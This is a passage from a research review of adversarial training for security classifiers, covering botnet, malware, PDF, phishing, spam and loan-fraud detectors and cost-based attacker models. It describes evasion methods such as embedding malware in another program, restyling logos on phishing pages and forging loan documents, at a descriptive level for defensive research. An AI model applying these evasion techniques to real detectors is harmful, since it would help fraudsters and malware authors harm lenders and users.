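Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, compared training on unrealistic and realistic adversarial examples in three fields. The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example, so defenders would save a great deal of computing if training on unrealistic examples protected against them. The researchers first used the same number of examples for each method, then tried more unrealistic examples where that training had fallen short.

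Training on norm-bounded examples worked best for neural networks that detect traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. The realistic attack, FENCE, changes the feature with the largest gradient and then adjusts the features tied to it. For example, when it adds packets, it also increases the number of bytes. PGD ignores these ties, and none of its rows satisfied the known constraints. Yet PGD training raised the share of attacked rows classified correctly from 0%, 85% and 71% on three datasets to 100% on all three. (The paper's text also gives 96% and 99.7%, without explaining the difference.) FENCE training also reached 100% but reduced ordinary performance more. On one dataset, AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.72 with FENCE training and to 0.79 with PGD training.

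Both attacks had the same L2 limit during training, so PGD could reach every row that FENCE could. This is the case where the inequality above implies protection. The experiment shows that training on impossible rows can protect against possible ones within the same limit. It doesn't show what happens when a real attacker exceeds that limit.

On text, training on unrealistic adversarial examples only partly protected the model against realistic attacks. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, changes characters within words, for example turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms. The table shows the percentage of attacked sentences that the model classified correctly.

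| Dataset and attack | No defence | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Film reviews, PWWS | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| News, TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| News, PWWS | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |

Training on misspellings achieved between 12% and 56% of the improvement that training on synonyms did. Training on them for 20 passes through the data instead of five didn't close the gap. However, DeepWordBug, the attack that produces the misspellings, isn't norm-bounded, so these results are evidence about training on unrealistic examples in general more than about norms.

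The results were worst for malware. The realistic attack, AIMED, makes ten changes to a Windows program and runs the new version in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, to check that it still works. An undefended random forest detected 76.3% of the altered programs. Retraining on PGD examples raised this to 76.8%, while retraining on AIMED's own examples raised it to 95.2%. Retraining on examples from MoEvA2, the genetic attack constrained by rules about the features, gave a detection rate of 75.8%. Quadrupling the number of PGD and MoEvA2 examples to 6,000 made no difference.

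### Direction and distance

To explain these differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the attacks moved each row. They measured how closely the directions of two attacks matched using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also measured how far each attack moved the row, as a fraction of the distance to the nearest real row that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants.

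| Field | Similarity of direction | Distance, unrealistic attack | Distance, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnets | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Text (reviews and tweets) | 0.89 to 0.92 | 0.78 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 42.26 |

The botnet attacks also relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. In malware, PGD made tiny changes to almost every feature, while AIMED made large changes to a different set. A few extreme files may dominate AIMED's average distance, since one of the standard deviations reported with these figures is 629.

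Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that training on unrealistic examples helps when they resemble realistic ones in direction, distance and the features they change. Evidence from three fields is too little to establish a rule, and similar distance doesn't seem essential, since PGD training still worked on two of the three botnet datasets where FENCE moved rows about four times as far as PGD. A defender also needs some realistic examples to check for this resemblance, though a small sample might be enough.

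The malware test put PGD at a disadvantage. A random forest has no useful gradient, so the researchers generated the PGD examples on a separate neural network and added them to the forest's training data. They did this only once, without attacking the retrained forest with PGD and training it again. The failure may therefore be due as much to the single round of very small changes as to the use of a norm.

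### Repeated training on PDF malware

A study of malicious PDF files used a more thorough procedure. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, attacked the detector, added the successful evasions to its training data, retrained it and repeated the process. Their simplified attacker edits the features directly and looks for the row x that minimises

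f(x) + λ‖x − x_M‖²

where f(x) is the detector's score, x_M is the original malicious file and λ sets the penalty for distance. This attacker has no fixed limit, but pays for distance in the squared L2 norm. Three of the four detectors use only features that are 0 or 1, so each change adds exactly 1 to the squared distance. For those detectors, the norm amounts to charging the same price, λ, for every change.

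The realistic attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a real PDF and uses a sandbox to check that the file is still malicious. The next table gives the percentage of 100 malicious test files on which EvadeML failed. SL2013 and Hidost classify a file by how its objects are connected, and the two versions of PDFRate classify it by its content and metadata.

| Detector | No defence | Trained with the norm | Norm plus conserved features | Trained on EvadeML |
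|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numeric features | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |
| PDFRate, 0/1 features | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Norm-based training was as good as realistic training on the content-based detectors, although the last of these needed no defence. On the structural detectors, it achieved well over half of the possible gain, but EvadeML still succeeded on 30% to 38% of files. This is much better than the result for Windows malware and suggests that repeated training can make a norm useful even when the changes it permits aren't realistic.

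### Features the attacker has to keep

Tong and colleagues then made one change to the simplified attacker. They identified conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware, and kept the simplified attacker from modifying them during training. One example is the path to a script that runs when someone opens the file. SL2013 has only eight conserved features among more than 6,000, and Hidost has seven among 961.

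Holding these few features fixed removed most of the remaining weakness. It also improved ordinary performance, because training no longer included malware without the parts that make it work. For SL2013, AUC stayed above 0.999, whereas norm-based training alone had noticeably reduced detection at low false alarm rates.

A defender can't find the conserved features just by picking the most predictive ones. A standard statistical method selected eight features for SL2013, and only three of them were conserved. Features involving JavaScript, the obvious choice for an expert, gave 100% protection on SL2013 but only 53% on Hidost. A detector that used only the eight conserved features resisted EvadeML completely but raised too many false alarms to be practical.

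Conserving a feature is equivalent to giving it an infinite cost while all the other features share the same finite cost. The experiment therefore supports adding knowledge about the attacker to a norm, even if that knowledge is only a short list of impossible changes. It doesn't test whether finer differences in cost would help further.

### Training on one realistic attack can be too narrow

The same study contains the best evidence in favour of norms. Tong and colleagues attacked the models trained on EvadeML with other methods, including MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add to a malicious file. MalGAN evaded most of these models every time, but it never evaded the models trained with a norm and conserved features.

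Another attack rewrote important names inside the PDF as hexadecimal codes, which PDFRate's feature extractor failed to recognise. This could hide even the conserved features. Even so, with numeric features, the norm-trained version resisted the attack on 100% of files, compared with only 30% for the EvadeML-trained version. With 0/1 features, the version trained with conserved features resisted on 98%.

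A realistic attack program tries only the changes its designers thought of, and a model trained on it may learn to recognise patterns specific to that program. A norm bound covers a wide range of changes, regardless of how an attacker would make them. Training on one realistic attack can still protect against another. For text models, training on TextFooler also protected against PWWS. But both of those attacks replace words with synonyms, so they are more alike than EvadeML and MalGAN are.

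Cost-based defences can also be too narrow. If the price list omits a cheap manipulation, the region used for training will leave out attacks that an adversary can afford. Kireev and colleagues train against a full region defined by prices rather than the output of one attack program. This should make their method less narrow than EvadeML training, though nobody has tested it against such a variety of attacks.

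### Tabular networks under a constraint-aware attack

The malware and PDF experiments used specialised features. For more ordinary tables, the main evidence comes from experiments with CAA, the attack that combines gradients with a genetic search and counts impossible rows as failures. Its designers trained networks on plain PGD examples and then attacked them with CAA. They reused the results in a larger benchmark, which Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) describe in *Tabular Bench*.

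The benchmark covers five datasets, five kinds of neural network and more than 200 trained models. It includes only public datasets whose features are real and have known relations to one another. CAA attacks only the class that an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or defaulted loans. The usual limit on the L2 distance is 0.5.

The middle columns of the table below give the percentage of rows in the attacked class that the model still classified correctly under CAA. The last two columns give its accuracy on all rows without an attack. RLN, VIME and STG are other neural network designs for tabular data.

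| Data and model | Under CAA, no defence | Under CAA, PGD training | All rows, no defence | All rows, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, TabTransformer | 8.9 | 56.7 | 94.0 | 93.1 |
| Phishing addresses, RLN | 10.8 | 56.2 | 94.5 | 93.3 |
| Phishing addresses, TabNet | 11.0 | 91.8 | 94.6 | 70.0 |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 7.9 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 59.0 |
| Loans, RLN | 0.0 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 62.8 |
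| Loans, VIME | 2.4 | 10.4 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| Loans, STG | 53.6 | 12.1 | 64.6 | 78.8 |
| Botnet traffic, VIME | 40.8 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Hospital survival, TabTransformer | 45.9 | 65.1 | 81.0 | 79.4 |
| Hospital survival, TabNet | 5.3 | 58.4 | 77.7 | 10.4 |

TabTransformer and RLN are the clearest successes. On phishing addresses, both gained more than 45 points under attack and lost about one point of ordinary accuracy. On loans, they gained more than 60 points under attack. PGD doesn't enforce the constraints that CAA does, so these results support the claim that training on unrealistic examples can protect against feasible attacks. Because CAA's genetic search doesn't depend on gradients, the botnet result also makes it less likely that the perfect scores against FENCE came only from a weakness of gradient attacks.

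### A detector that flags nearly everything

TabNet's gain of 80.8 points on phishing addresses is the largest in the benchmark, but it is mostly misleading, because the model became hard to evade by flagging most addresses, including legitimate ones. After PGD training, it caught 99.4% of phishing addresses, but only 62.6% of the addresses it flagged were phishing. Since the two classes are equally common, it must have flagged about 59% of legitimate addresses.

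The hospital model was more extreme, predicting death for nearly every patient when about 9% died, and its overall accuracy fell to 10.4%. On loans, TabNet made the opposite error and predicted that every borrower would repay. On botnet traffic, it missed almost all the malicious connections.

Accuracy on all rows can mislead too. For STG on loans, it rose from 64.6% to 78.8% because the defended model approved far more borrowers, and about 80% of borrowers repay. Even without an attack, the share of bad loans the model caught fell from 66.4% to 15.6%. Robust accuracy on the attacked class and a measure of false alarms need to appear together, because neither is much use alone.

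Simonetto and colleagues noticed that TabNet's accuracy on the attacked class fell to nearly zero on the loan and botnet data. By the same measure, the phishing and hospital models seemed to improve. The benchmark's appendix contains the figures that show the problem.

Adding synthetic training data sometimes improved robustness. The benchmark tried six ways of creating synthetic rows, including Cutmix, which mixes half the features of one row with half of another from the same class. Cutmix gave the best robustness most often, in seven of 20 combinations of dataset and model. On the loan data, synthetic rows from another method, TVAE, raised the PGD-trained VIME model's accuracy under attack from 10.4% to 66.1%, while its overall accuracy fell from 65.1% to 62.8%. Conclusions about a defence can therefore depend on training details unrelated to the threat model.

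### What an L2 limit leaves out

CAA ignores what attacks cost, so the benchmark tests whether norm-based training protects against feasible attacks, but not whether it protects against the most affordable ones.

The norm bound may exclude important attacks. If one-hot columns count as ordinary 0s and 1s, switching one category gives an L2 distance of 1.41. A bound of 0.5 would rule out changing a phone type or an email domain, which are the cheapest changes in the card fraud data used by Kireev and colleagues.

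The benchmark's malware results support the same conclusion. Its undefended networks kept between 93% and 97% accuracy under CAA, so Simonetto and colleagues call them completely robust. The data come from the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, where AIMED got about a quarter of its altered programs past an undefended random forest. The models differ, so this isn't a direct contradiction. But AIMED changes programs much more than the other attacks in that study, and a small L2 limit would exclude such large changes, so a model can look safe in a test that leaves out what a malware author would do.

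Protection within the limit can also disappear when attacks exceed it. When the researchers raised the limit from 0.5 to 5, the PGD-trained TabNet's accuracy on phishing addresses fell to zero, while versions also trained on synthetic data stayed above 40%. These limits are arbitrary to a phisher, since a longer web address may cost nothing.

### Different attacks on loan applications

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) reach a more cautious conclusion about transfer in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*. They used loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer platform that connects borrowers directly with lenders, and let the simulated attacker change only features that an applicant can alter.

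They trained logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and a transformer against four attacks: PGD, the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool, and salt-and-pepper noise, which corrupts values without using a gradient. They then tested each defended model against all four. They also trained some models on a mixture of attacks.

Training sharply improved robustness to the attack used in training. This improvement carried over well to other gradient-based attacks but only weakly to the noise. Training on the mixture gave the most balanced protection and preserved performance on unaltered applications. Niewzwaag and colleagues therefore warn that testing a defence only against the attack used to train it overstates its value.

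The weak result on noise shows that success against PGD is limited evidence of robustness to other kinds of change. It doesn't show that norm-based training would fail against a forged payslip, because noise is a poor model of a dishonest applicant, who chooses which details to falsify. Restricting the attack to features that applicants control makes it more realistic, but none of these four methods accounts for what a false statement would cost or how much the applicant would gain from the loan.

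### Norms and prices at equal accuracy

The literature seems to lack the comparison that would answer this question for fraud and credit. Researchers would train two copies of the same neural network, one on examples limited by an ordinary norm and the other on examples limited by what the changes cost the attacker. They would adjust the limits until both copies had the same accuracy on unaltered data and similar false-alarm rates. Testing both with an attack that accounts for those costs would then show which copy costs more to evade or leaves the attacker with less profit.

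The closest available comparison is the Twitter spam experiment by Chen and colleagues. Cost-aware trees were harder to evade than trees trained with the same limit on every feature when accuracy was about 96.5%, but easier to evade when it was about 94.5%. The two methods also chose splits differently, so even this comparison can't isolate the effect of costs.

Prices should help on the card fraud data because an unweighted norm can't cover the 30-cent attack without also covering some attacks that use a $20 card. A model trained with that norm would have to rely less on card type, even if the likely fraudsters couldn't afford to change it. The loss in accuracy could be one point or ten, and measuring it would show how much a defender gains from collecting prices.

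## Where do cost estimates come from, and what if they are wrong?

Defenders usually estimate an attacker's costs from expert judgement, prices on underground markets, or the time each change takes. They can also pay people to make the changes and measure how those people respond. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight did this with 1,557 people in Kenya in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), and believe they ran the first field test of a decision rule designed to withstand manipulation.

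### Market prices and judgement

Kireev and colleagues took some of their prices from darknet markets and based the rest on their own judgement. They expect attackers to know their own costs, but acknowledge that defenders often won't know what those costs are.

A market price also has to match the feature the model uses. In the bot-detection data, Kireev and colleagues assign a cost of $0.025 to changing the average number of likes per tweet. If that is the price of one like, raising the average by one on an account with 1,000 tweets would take 1,000 likes and cost $25.

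Some attackers pay less than the market price. A thief who already has several stolen cards pays nothing extra to switch between them, while a first-time buyer has to find a seller and may get cheated. A defender who needs a lower bound on cost should use the thief's costs.

Estimates based on time, like those in the phishing study by Allagan and colleagues, don't require a market. But a defender can't subtract hours from a gain in dollars without first putting a price on an hour of the attacker's work.

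Past manipulation is another source of evidence. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Indonesia in which adding a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, to look poorer. This shows that people respond to a rule, but researchers can infer the cost of manipulation only if they also know how much people expected to gain.

### Paying people to change how they use their phones

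Many lenders in Kenya decide whom to lend to, and how much, based on how applicants use their phones. At the time of the study, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Borrowers try to influence these decisions. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts.

Financial regulations prevented Björkegren and colleagues from making loans, so they built an app that paid small rewards instead. They recruited smartphone owners in public places around Nairobi. The app recorded when people called or texted, which apps they used, where they were and when they charged their phones, but not what they said or wrote.

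The experiment had three parts:

1. In some weeks, participants got no reward for changing anything, which showed how they normally used their phones.
2. In other weeks, the app paid for one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent in the evening. The researchers varied the behaviour and the rate at random. Some rates were negative, so participants lost money for each call they received, for example.
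3. In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people whose phone use made them look like high earners, or like people with some other characteristic. Some participants saw only this offer. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how each change would affect their payment.

The researchers wanted to measure the cost of gaming once people had learned how to do it, so they held focus groups to find the easiest ways to change each behaviour and discussed these methods with every participant at the start.

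### From a response to a cost

The calculation starts from the idea that people keep changing their behaviour until the next change is no longer worth the effort. If someone makes d more calls or texts than usual, the cost is

½ c d²

where c measures how hard that behaviour is to change. With a reward of β for each extra action, the person gains βd − ½cd². This is greatest when

d = β / c

so the researchers can divide the reward by the response to find c. They estimated c at 0.035 for sending texts and 0.591 for making calls, with rewards measured in cents. A reward of one cent per action should therefore lead to about 29 more texts a week, but fewer than two more calls.

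Under this formula, the first extra text costs almost nothing, and each one costs slightly more than the last. Sending 29 texts takes about 14 cents' worth of effort, half of what the person earns from them. If each unit of a numeric feature had a flat price, as Kireev and colleagues assume, people would change nothing when the reward per unit was below that price and as much as possible when it was above.

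Costs also varied between people. Participants who said they had good technical skills found their behaviour about 10% easier to change. When differences that the survey didn't explain are included, someone at the 90th percentile for ease of gaming found it 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th.

The model also allowed a reward for one behaviour to affect another. For example, paying people to make calls that nobody answered seemed to make them send more texts. These effects were too noisy to estimate well, so the researchers set them to zero. Their final costs are therefore additive, like those of Kireev and colleagues.

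The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a later, retitled version of the study, lists costs for 64 behaviours. The estimates range from 0.03 for sending a text to about 184 billion for spending one more percentage point of the week near the research centre.

The highest estimates are hard to take literally. The estimated cost of using Instagram on one more day is about 7.5 million, which implies that paying someone a dollar a day to open the app would have practically no effect. The experiment probably detected little response, perhaps because few participants had that challenge. The fitting method also raises cost estimates when the evidence is weak, to avoid fitting noise. For security, this bias is in the wrong direction, because a defender could mistake an easily changed feature for a safe one.

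### How the adjusted rule performed

Björkegren and colleagues compared two kinds of rule, each limited to three features. The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors. The adjusted rule also accounted for how people would respond. With one feature, it minimises the average of

[y − β₀ − β(x + β/c_i)]²

Here y is the payment the person should get, x is their normal behaviour, β₀ is a fixed amount and β is the payment per action. β/c_i is the predicted change for person i. If everyone found gaming equally easy, it would raise all payments by the same amount, and lowering β₀ would cancel the effect. Gaming makes the rule less accurate when some people are better at it, because the payment partly reflects that skill.

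These are the rules for identifying high earners. The last two columns give the payment in cents for each action.

| Behaviour | Cost c | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.591 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Outgoing texts | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming texts | 0.038 | +0.065 | not used |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | not used | −0.121 |

The adjusted rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are hard to change, and reduces the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters.

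The next table shows each rule's root mean squared error in dollars. This measures typical error and gives extra weight to large mistakes. The combined results cover income, intelligence test scores and overall phone activity.

| | Income, ordinary | Income, adjusted | Combined, ordinary | Combined, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for gaming | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Reward offered, rule secret | 3.24 | 3.23 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
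| Reward offered, rule disclosed | 3.87 | 3.66 | 4.93 | 4.31 |

When participants could see the rule, the adjusted version had a 13% lower combined error than the ordinary one. Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues report an increase of only 8% for a policymaker who switches to the adjusted rule, but they compare the disclosed adjusted rule with the secret ordinary one. The adjusted rule was also more accurate than the ordinary one when both were secret, and disclosure raised its error by 13%.

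*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later draft, revises the 8% to 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. It reports that switching rules reduces the cost of disclosure by 59%, with a standard error of 18.7 points. The benefit is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The experiment also tested the cost estimates, because the researchers used them to predict each rule's error after disclosure. They correctly predicted that the adjusted rule would have a lower error than the ordinary rule, but not by how much. For income, they predicted a difference of $0.83 and measured $0.21. For the combined results, they predicted $0.49 and measured $0.62.

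The income result is less useful than it looks because phone use was a poor predictor of income, with the three features explaining less than 2% of the variation between people. Paying everyone the same amount, the equivalent of the masked-feature baseline, would have been impossible to game and would have had only about 1% more error than the ordinary rule had without gaming. Phone use predicted overall activity much better, with three features explaining about 62% of the variation.

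People also had little reason to change their behaviour in the final stage. One of the disclosed rules paid 5 shillings (about 5 cents) for every ten calls. On average, participants who saw a rule for income made about 12 more calls, sent 16 fewer texts and received 12 fewer, but none of these changes was statistically significant. At the ordinary rule's rates, these changes would add about 13 cents to a payment that averaged $3.30. Most of the extra error must therefore come from a few people who changed much more than average, or from chance.

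### Can people guess the costs instead?

An experiment like this takes months and many participants. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that it won't be feasible in many settings, so they asked 177 people to predict how participants would respond to rewards. The group included researchers with PhDs, research assistants, staff at the Nairobi research centre who hadn't worked on the experiment, and American crowd workers. The costs implied by their predictions correlated with the measured costs at 0.75 but were generally too low.

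This looks encouraging because a defender needs a ranking of costs and can tolerate estimates that are too low. The 2026 appendix also reports costs from a survey that asked hypothetical questions, but those results are worse.

| Behaviour | Measured cost | Cost from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 3.8 |
| Making a call | 0.480 | 5.4 |
| Making a call that nobody answers | 1.914 | 5.4 |
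| Receiving a text on the busiest day for texts | 3.471 | 5.2 |

The measured costs in this table differ by a factor of about 100, while the survey estimates are all similar. The survey overestimated the cost of sending a text more than a hundredfold, so a defender relying on it would have greatly underestimated the threat from the easiest attack.

Even so, using the survey costs was better than using none for predicting income. Björkegren and colleagues calculated that the ordinary rule would have an error of $3.88 once disclosed, compared with $3.64 for a rule built on survey costs and $3.59 for one built on measured costs. The survey costs therefore gave about 80% of the improvement that measured costs did, though they gave none for predicting intelligence scores. These figures come from the fitted model of behaviour, since no participant faced a rule based on the survey.

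For fraud, it would be sensible to ask experts which changes are cheap and then test those changes directly. A security team can register an email address or alter a device's settings in an afternoon and record the cost of each change.

### What volunteers can show about fraudsters

The participants were ordinary phone users. They could earn at most about $10 a week, each challenge lasted less than a week, and nobody faced punishment for gaming the app. A professional fraudster can spend months finding a method, automate it and use it on many accounts. The measured costs are therefore probably higher than a professional's would be, at least for changes that software can make.

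Legal risk has the opposite effect, because it raises the cost of fraud above that of the same action in an experiment. Many of the attacks in this literature also can't be studied this way, since researchers couldn't reasonably pay volunteers to buy stolen cards or forge diplomas.

The experiment is better evidence about borrowers who change their own habits to get a larger loan. It shows that such people respond to small rewards, and respond much more when the change is easy. It also suggests that keeping the formula secret can make gaming ineffective. Participants who didn't know the formula for income tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded, although these changes were also too noisy to be sure of.

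A lender could learn about real attackers by experimenting with its own rule. The 2026 appendix explains how to estimate costs when a rule is already in use and people may already be gaming it. The lender would randomly vary the weight on each behaviour and measure how applicants, including any dishonest ones, respond. This requires more assumptions than the Kenyan experiment, because the lender never observes normal behaviour directly. The lender would also have to make some decisions with a rule it expects to be slightly worse.

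Loan applicants may appear only once, so Björkegren and colleagues repeated their analysis using one randomly chosen week per participant. The estimated costs of the different behaviours stayed about the same, but the estimated effect of technical skill varied widely depending on which weeks were chosen.

### Costs that are too high or too low

Björkegren and colleagues ran a simulation in which the most predictive of three features was also the easiest to change. They designed it to show how ordinary methods can fail, so the size of the failure isn't typical. In one version, they set the costs used in the adjusted rule to twice their true values and ignored any interaction between features. The table shows the average squared error.

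| Rule | Nobody games it | People game it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Ordinary regression, retrained once | 3.28 | 626 |
| Adjusted, correct costs | 9.16 | 1.94 |
| Adjusted, wrong costs | 6.89 | 10.83 |
| Adjusted, wrong costs, then retrained twice | 10.69 | 2.45 |

Doubling the costs made the adjusted rule's error more than five times as large, but the error was still far lower than ordinary regression's. Retraining the rule on how people responded to it then removed most of that error. A rough estimate can therefore be a good starting point if the defender expects to update the model.

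The simulation also shows that when nobody games the rules, the rule adjusted for manipulation using correct costs has an error about 34 times that of ordinary regression.

The same trade-off applies when a defender uses a lower bound on costs, as Kireev and colleagues recommend. The bound for each change can't exceed its cost to the attacker who finds it easiest, so an average from an experiment or survey isn't enough.

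Setting costs too low has the same effect as assuming a larger budget. If a defender underestimates every price by a factor of three and keeps the budget at $10, the model trains against the same perturbations as it would with the true prices and a $30 budget. On the IEEE-CIS card fraud data, raising the budget from $10 to $30 lowered accuracy below that of the masked-feature baseline. An error of this size could therefore make the defence worse than masking the features.

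Underestimating an attacker's budget is more dangerous than overestimating it. Attackers with $1,000 made large profits against a model trained to resist attackers with $10. Kireev and colleagues call this dependence on correct assumptions the main limitation of their work, and say future research should look for defences that still protect when the assumptions are wrong.

Utility-bounded training also needs an estimate of the attacker's gain, which is safer to set too high than too low. If an applicant for a $500,000 loan wants a $10,000 profit, counting the whole loan as gain gives a budget of $490,000, while counting only a tenth of it gives $40,000. Few plausible errors in the price of a SIM card or a forged document would change the budget as much.

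### Attackers who are too powerful to be realistic

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, address the problem of overestimating the attacker. They model spam filtering as a game in which the defender trains a classifier and the attacker then changes messages to evade it. The defender chooses the classifier weights w that solve

minimise over w [ max over X in S(w) of F(w, X) ]

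F is the classifier's total loss on ordinary data and on the attacker's messages X. S(w) is the set of the attacker's best responses to the classifier. If several responses are equally good for the attacker, the defender prepares for the most harmful one, so this approach is called pessimistic.

In earlier versions of this game, the attacker could change messages without limit. The attacker's best response might then be to turn spam into a copy of a legitimate email, which would pass the filter but no longer advertise or steal anything. A classifier trained on such messages learns to stop attacks no spammer would make, and becomes worse at recognising real spam.

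Benfield and colleagues therefore require each altered message to stay similar to the original:

similarity(X_i, X_i⁰) ≥ δ

X_i⁰ is the original message and δ is a threshold that the defender chooses. For text, a language model turns each message into a vector of 128 numbers. The similarity between two messages is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

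One example is an email that says the recipient's account has been compromised and asks them to click a link. A reworded version has a similarity of 0.992 to the original, while a string of meaningless letters has a similarity of 0.735. The meaningless version is better at evading the filter, so an unrestricted attacker would choose it. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 rules out the meaningless version but still allows the reworded one.

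These figures don't quite support the claim that the reworded email evades detection. Under the paper's formula, its loss of 0.869 corresponds to an estimated spam probability of about 58%, so a filter with the usual 50% threshold would still catch it. The meaningless version, at about 36%, would get through. This doesn't affect the argument for a limit, but it shows that keeping a message's meaning can make evasion considerably harder.

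In their experiments, the restricted model performed better on average than the existing unrestricted approach. This supports the idea that overestimating an attacker harms performance, even when the aim is security. However, the experiments used text, and the model limits the attacker by similarity to the original rather than by expense. A similarity limit suits spam because a message that loses its meaning also loses its value to the spammer. It would be less appropriate for card fraud, since a stolen card works just as well however different the altered transaction looks.

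Benfield and colleagues' suggestions for choosing the threshold δ could help a defender who has no price list. They suggest collecting original messages and the altered versions that evaded a filter, then measuring how similar they are. They expect such pairs to be rare, so they also suggest trying several thresholds and keeping the one that works best. A bank could choose a budget in the same way, by training models with several budgets on older transactions and comparing them on more recent fraud. That fraud would reflect what attackers could afford, but only for attacks that the bank eventually discovered.

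### When prices fall

A lower bound is valid only while the prices it is based on remain accurate, and cheaper tools could make any of them too high. For example, image-generating software might let a loan applicant produce a convincing diploma for $10 instead of the assumed $1,000. Training a model with the old price and a $300 budget would not have covered a full change in education, which an applicant with $300 could now easily afford.

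A defender can test whether an error in a cost estimate matters by running the attack again with lower prices, without retraining the model. If dividing the price of a diploma by 100 barely changes the attacker's success rate, an accurate price isn't worth much effort. If the success rate rises sharply, the defender should find out what a diploma costs now and keep checking.

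## What should a realistic adversary model contain?

A realistic adversary model helps a defender predict which attacks people will try and which will be profitable. The best starting point is how attackers behave against working systems. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022), written with co-authors from Meta and the security industry, examines this behavior.

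### Attacks on working systems

An initial search of the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

They then examined a commercial phishing detector that classifies images of web pages. In July 2022, it was uncertain about 9,174 pages, which were passed to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Of those 100, phishers had restyled the company's name on 25, blurred the logo on 23 and left out the company's name on 16. Phishers have used similar tricks for decades, and none of these tricks requires computing gradients.

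This sample can't rule out gradient attacks, because it contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. If an attack had made the detector confident that a page was safe, no analyst would have seen that page. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't prove how anyone made a given page. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes blind changes, made without feedback from the detector, as the most practical attacks in network intrusion.

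A 2020 malware competition gave a similar result. Contestants had to alter 50 malicious programs so that they still worked but got past a set of detectors. The best detector stopped 77% of the altered programs. The winning attackers hid each malicious program inside another program, and all 50 got past every detector. This is a large change, so a test with a tight norm limit would probably have missed it.

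A spammer on Facebook has to evade several layers of defence, not just the content classifier. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as posting very fast. Only the fourth examines the content of a post. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer caught them, and the same post can get different responses at different times.

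A weakness in one component can still undermine the rest of the system. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines how an attack on Gmail's file-type identification model can weaken or bypass its malware detection as a whole. A realistic test therefore has to include the surrounding system, whether that system helps the defender or the attacker.

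### One false loan application

An attacker who faces several checks can't be sure of success, so the decision to attack depends on the expected profit:

expected profit = P(success) × gain − cost − P(caught) × penalty

Here is an example with invented numbers. A fraudster applies for a $10,000 loan and doesn't plan to repay it. The lender's model would reject an honest application, but it accepts one with a forged payslip and new phone details, which cost $500 in total. Staff then review the application, and they approve 60% of applications like it and catch the rest. A fraudster who is caught loses a usable identity and risks prosecution, and would pay $2,000 to avoid both.

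The lender then adds one check, asking the employer to confirm the applicant's income. This stops five in six of the false applications that would otherwise have succeeded.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 60% | 10% |
| Expected gain | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of the changes | $500 | $500 |
| Expected penalty | $800 | $1,800 |
| Expected profit | $4,700 | −$1,300 |

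The fraudster should apply in the first case and give up in the second. The classifier's robust accuracy is the same in both cases because the classifier hasn't changed. The utility that Kireev and colleagues use in their experiments, gain minus cost, is also the same, at $9,500. Without the detection term they suggest adding, their model would not account for the effect of the check.

The check doesn't deter everyone. With a 10% chance of success, the cost and the expected penalty add up to $2,300, so applying for any loan above $23,000 is still profitable on average. A fraudster who applies for $40,000 has an expected profit of $1,700. The lender may need a stricter check for larger loans.

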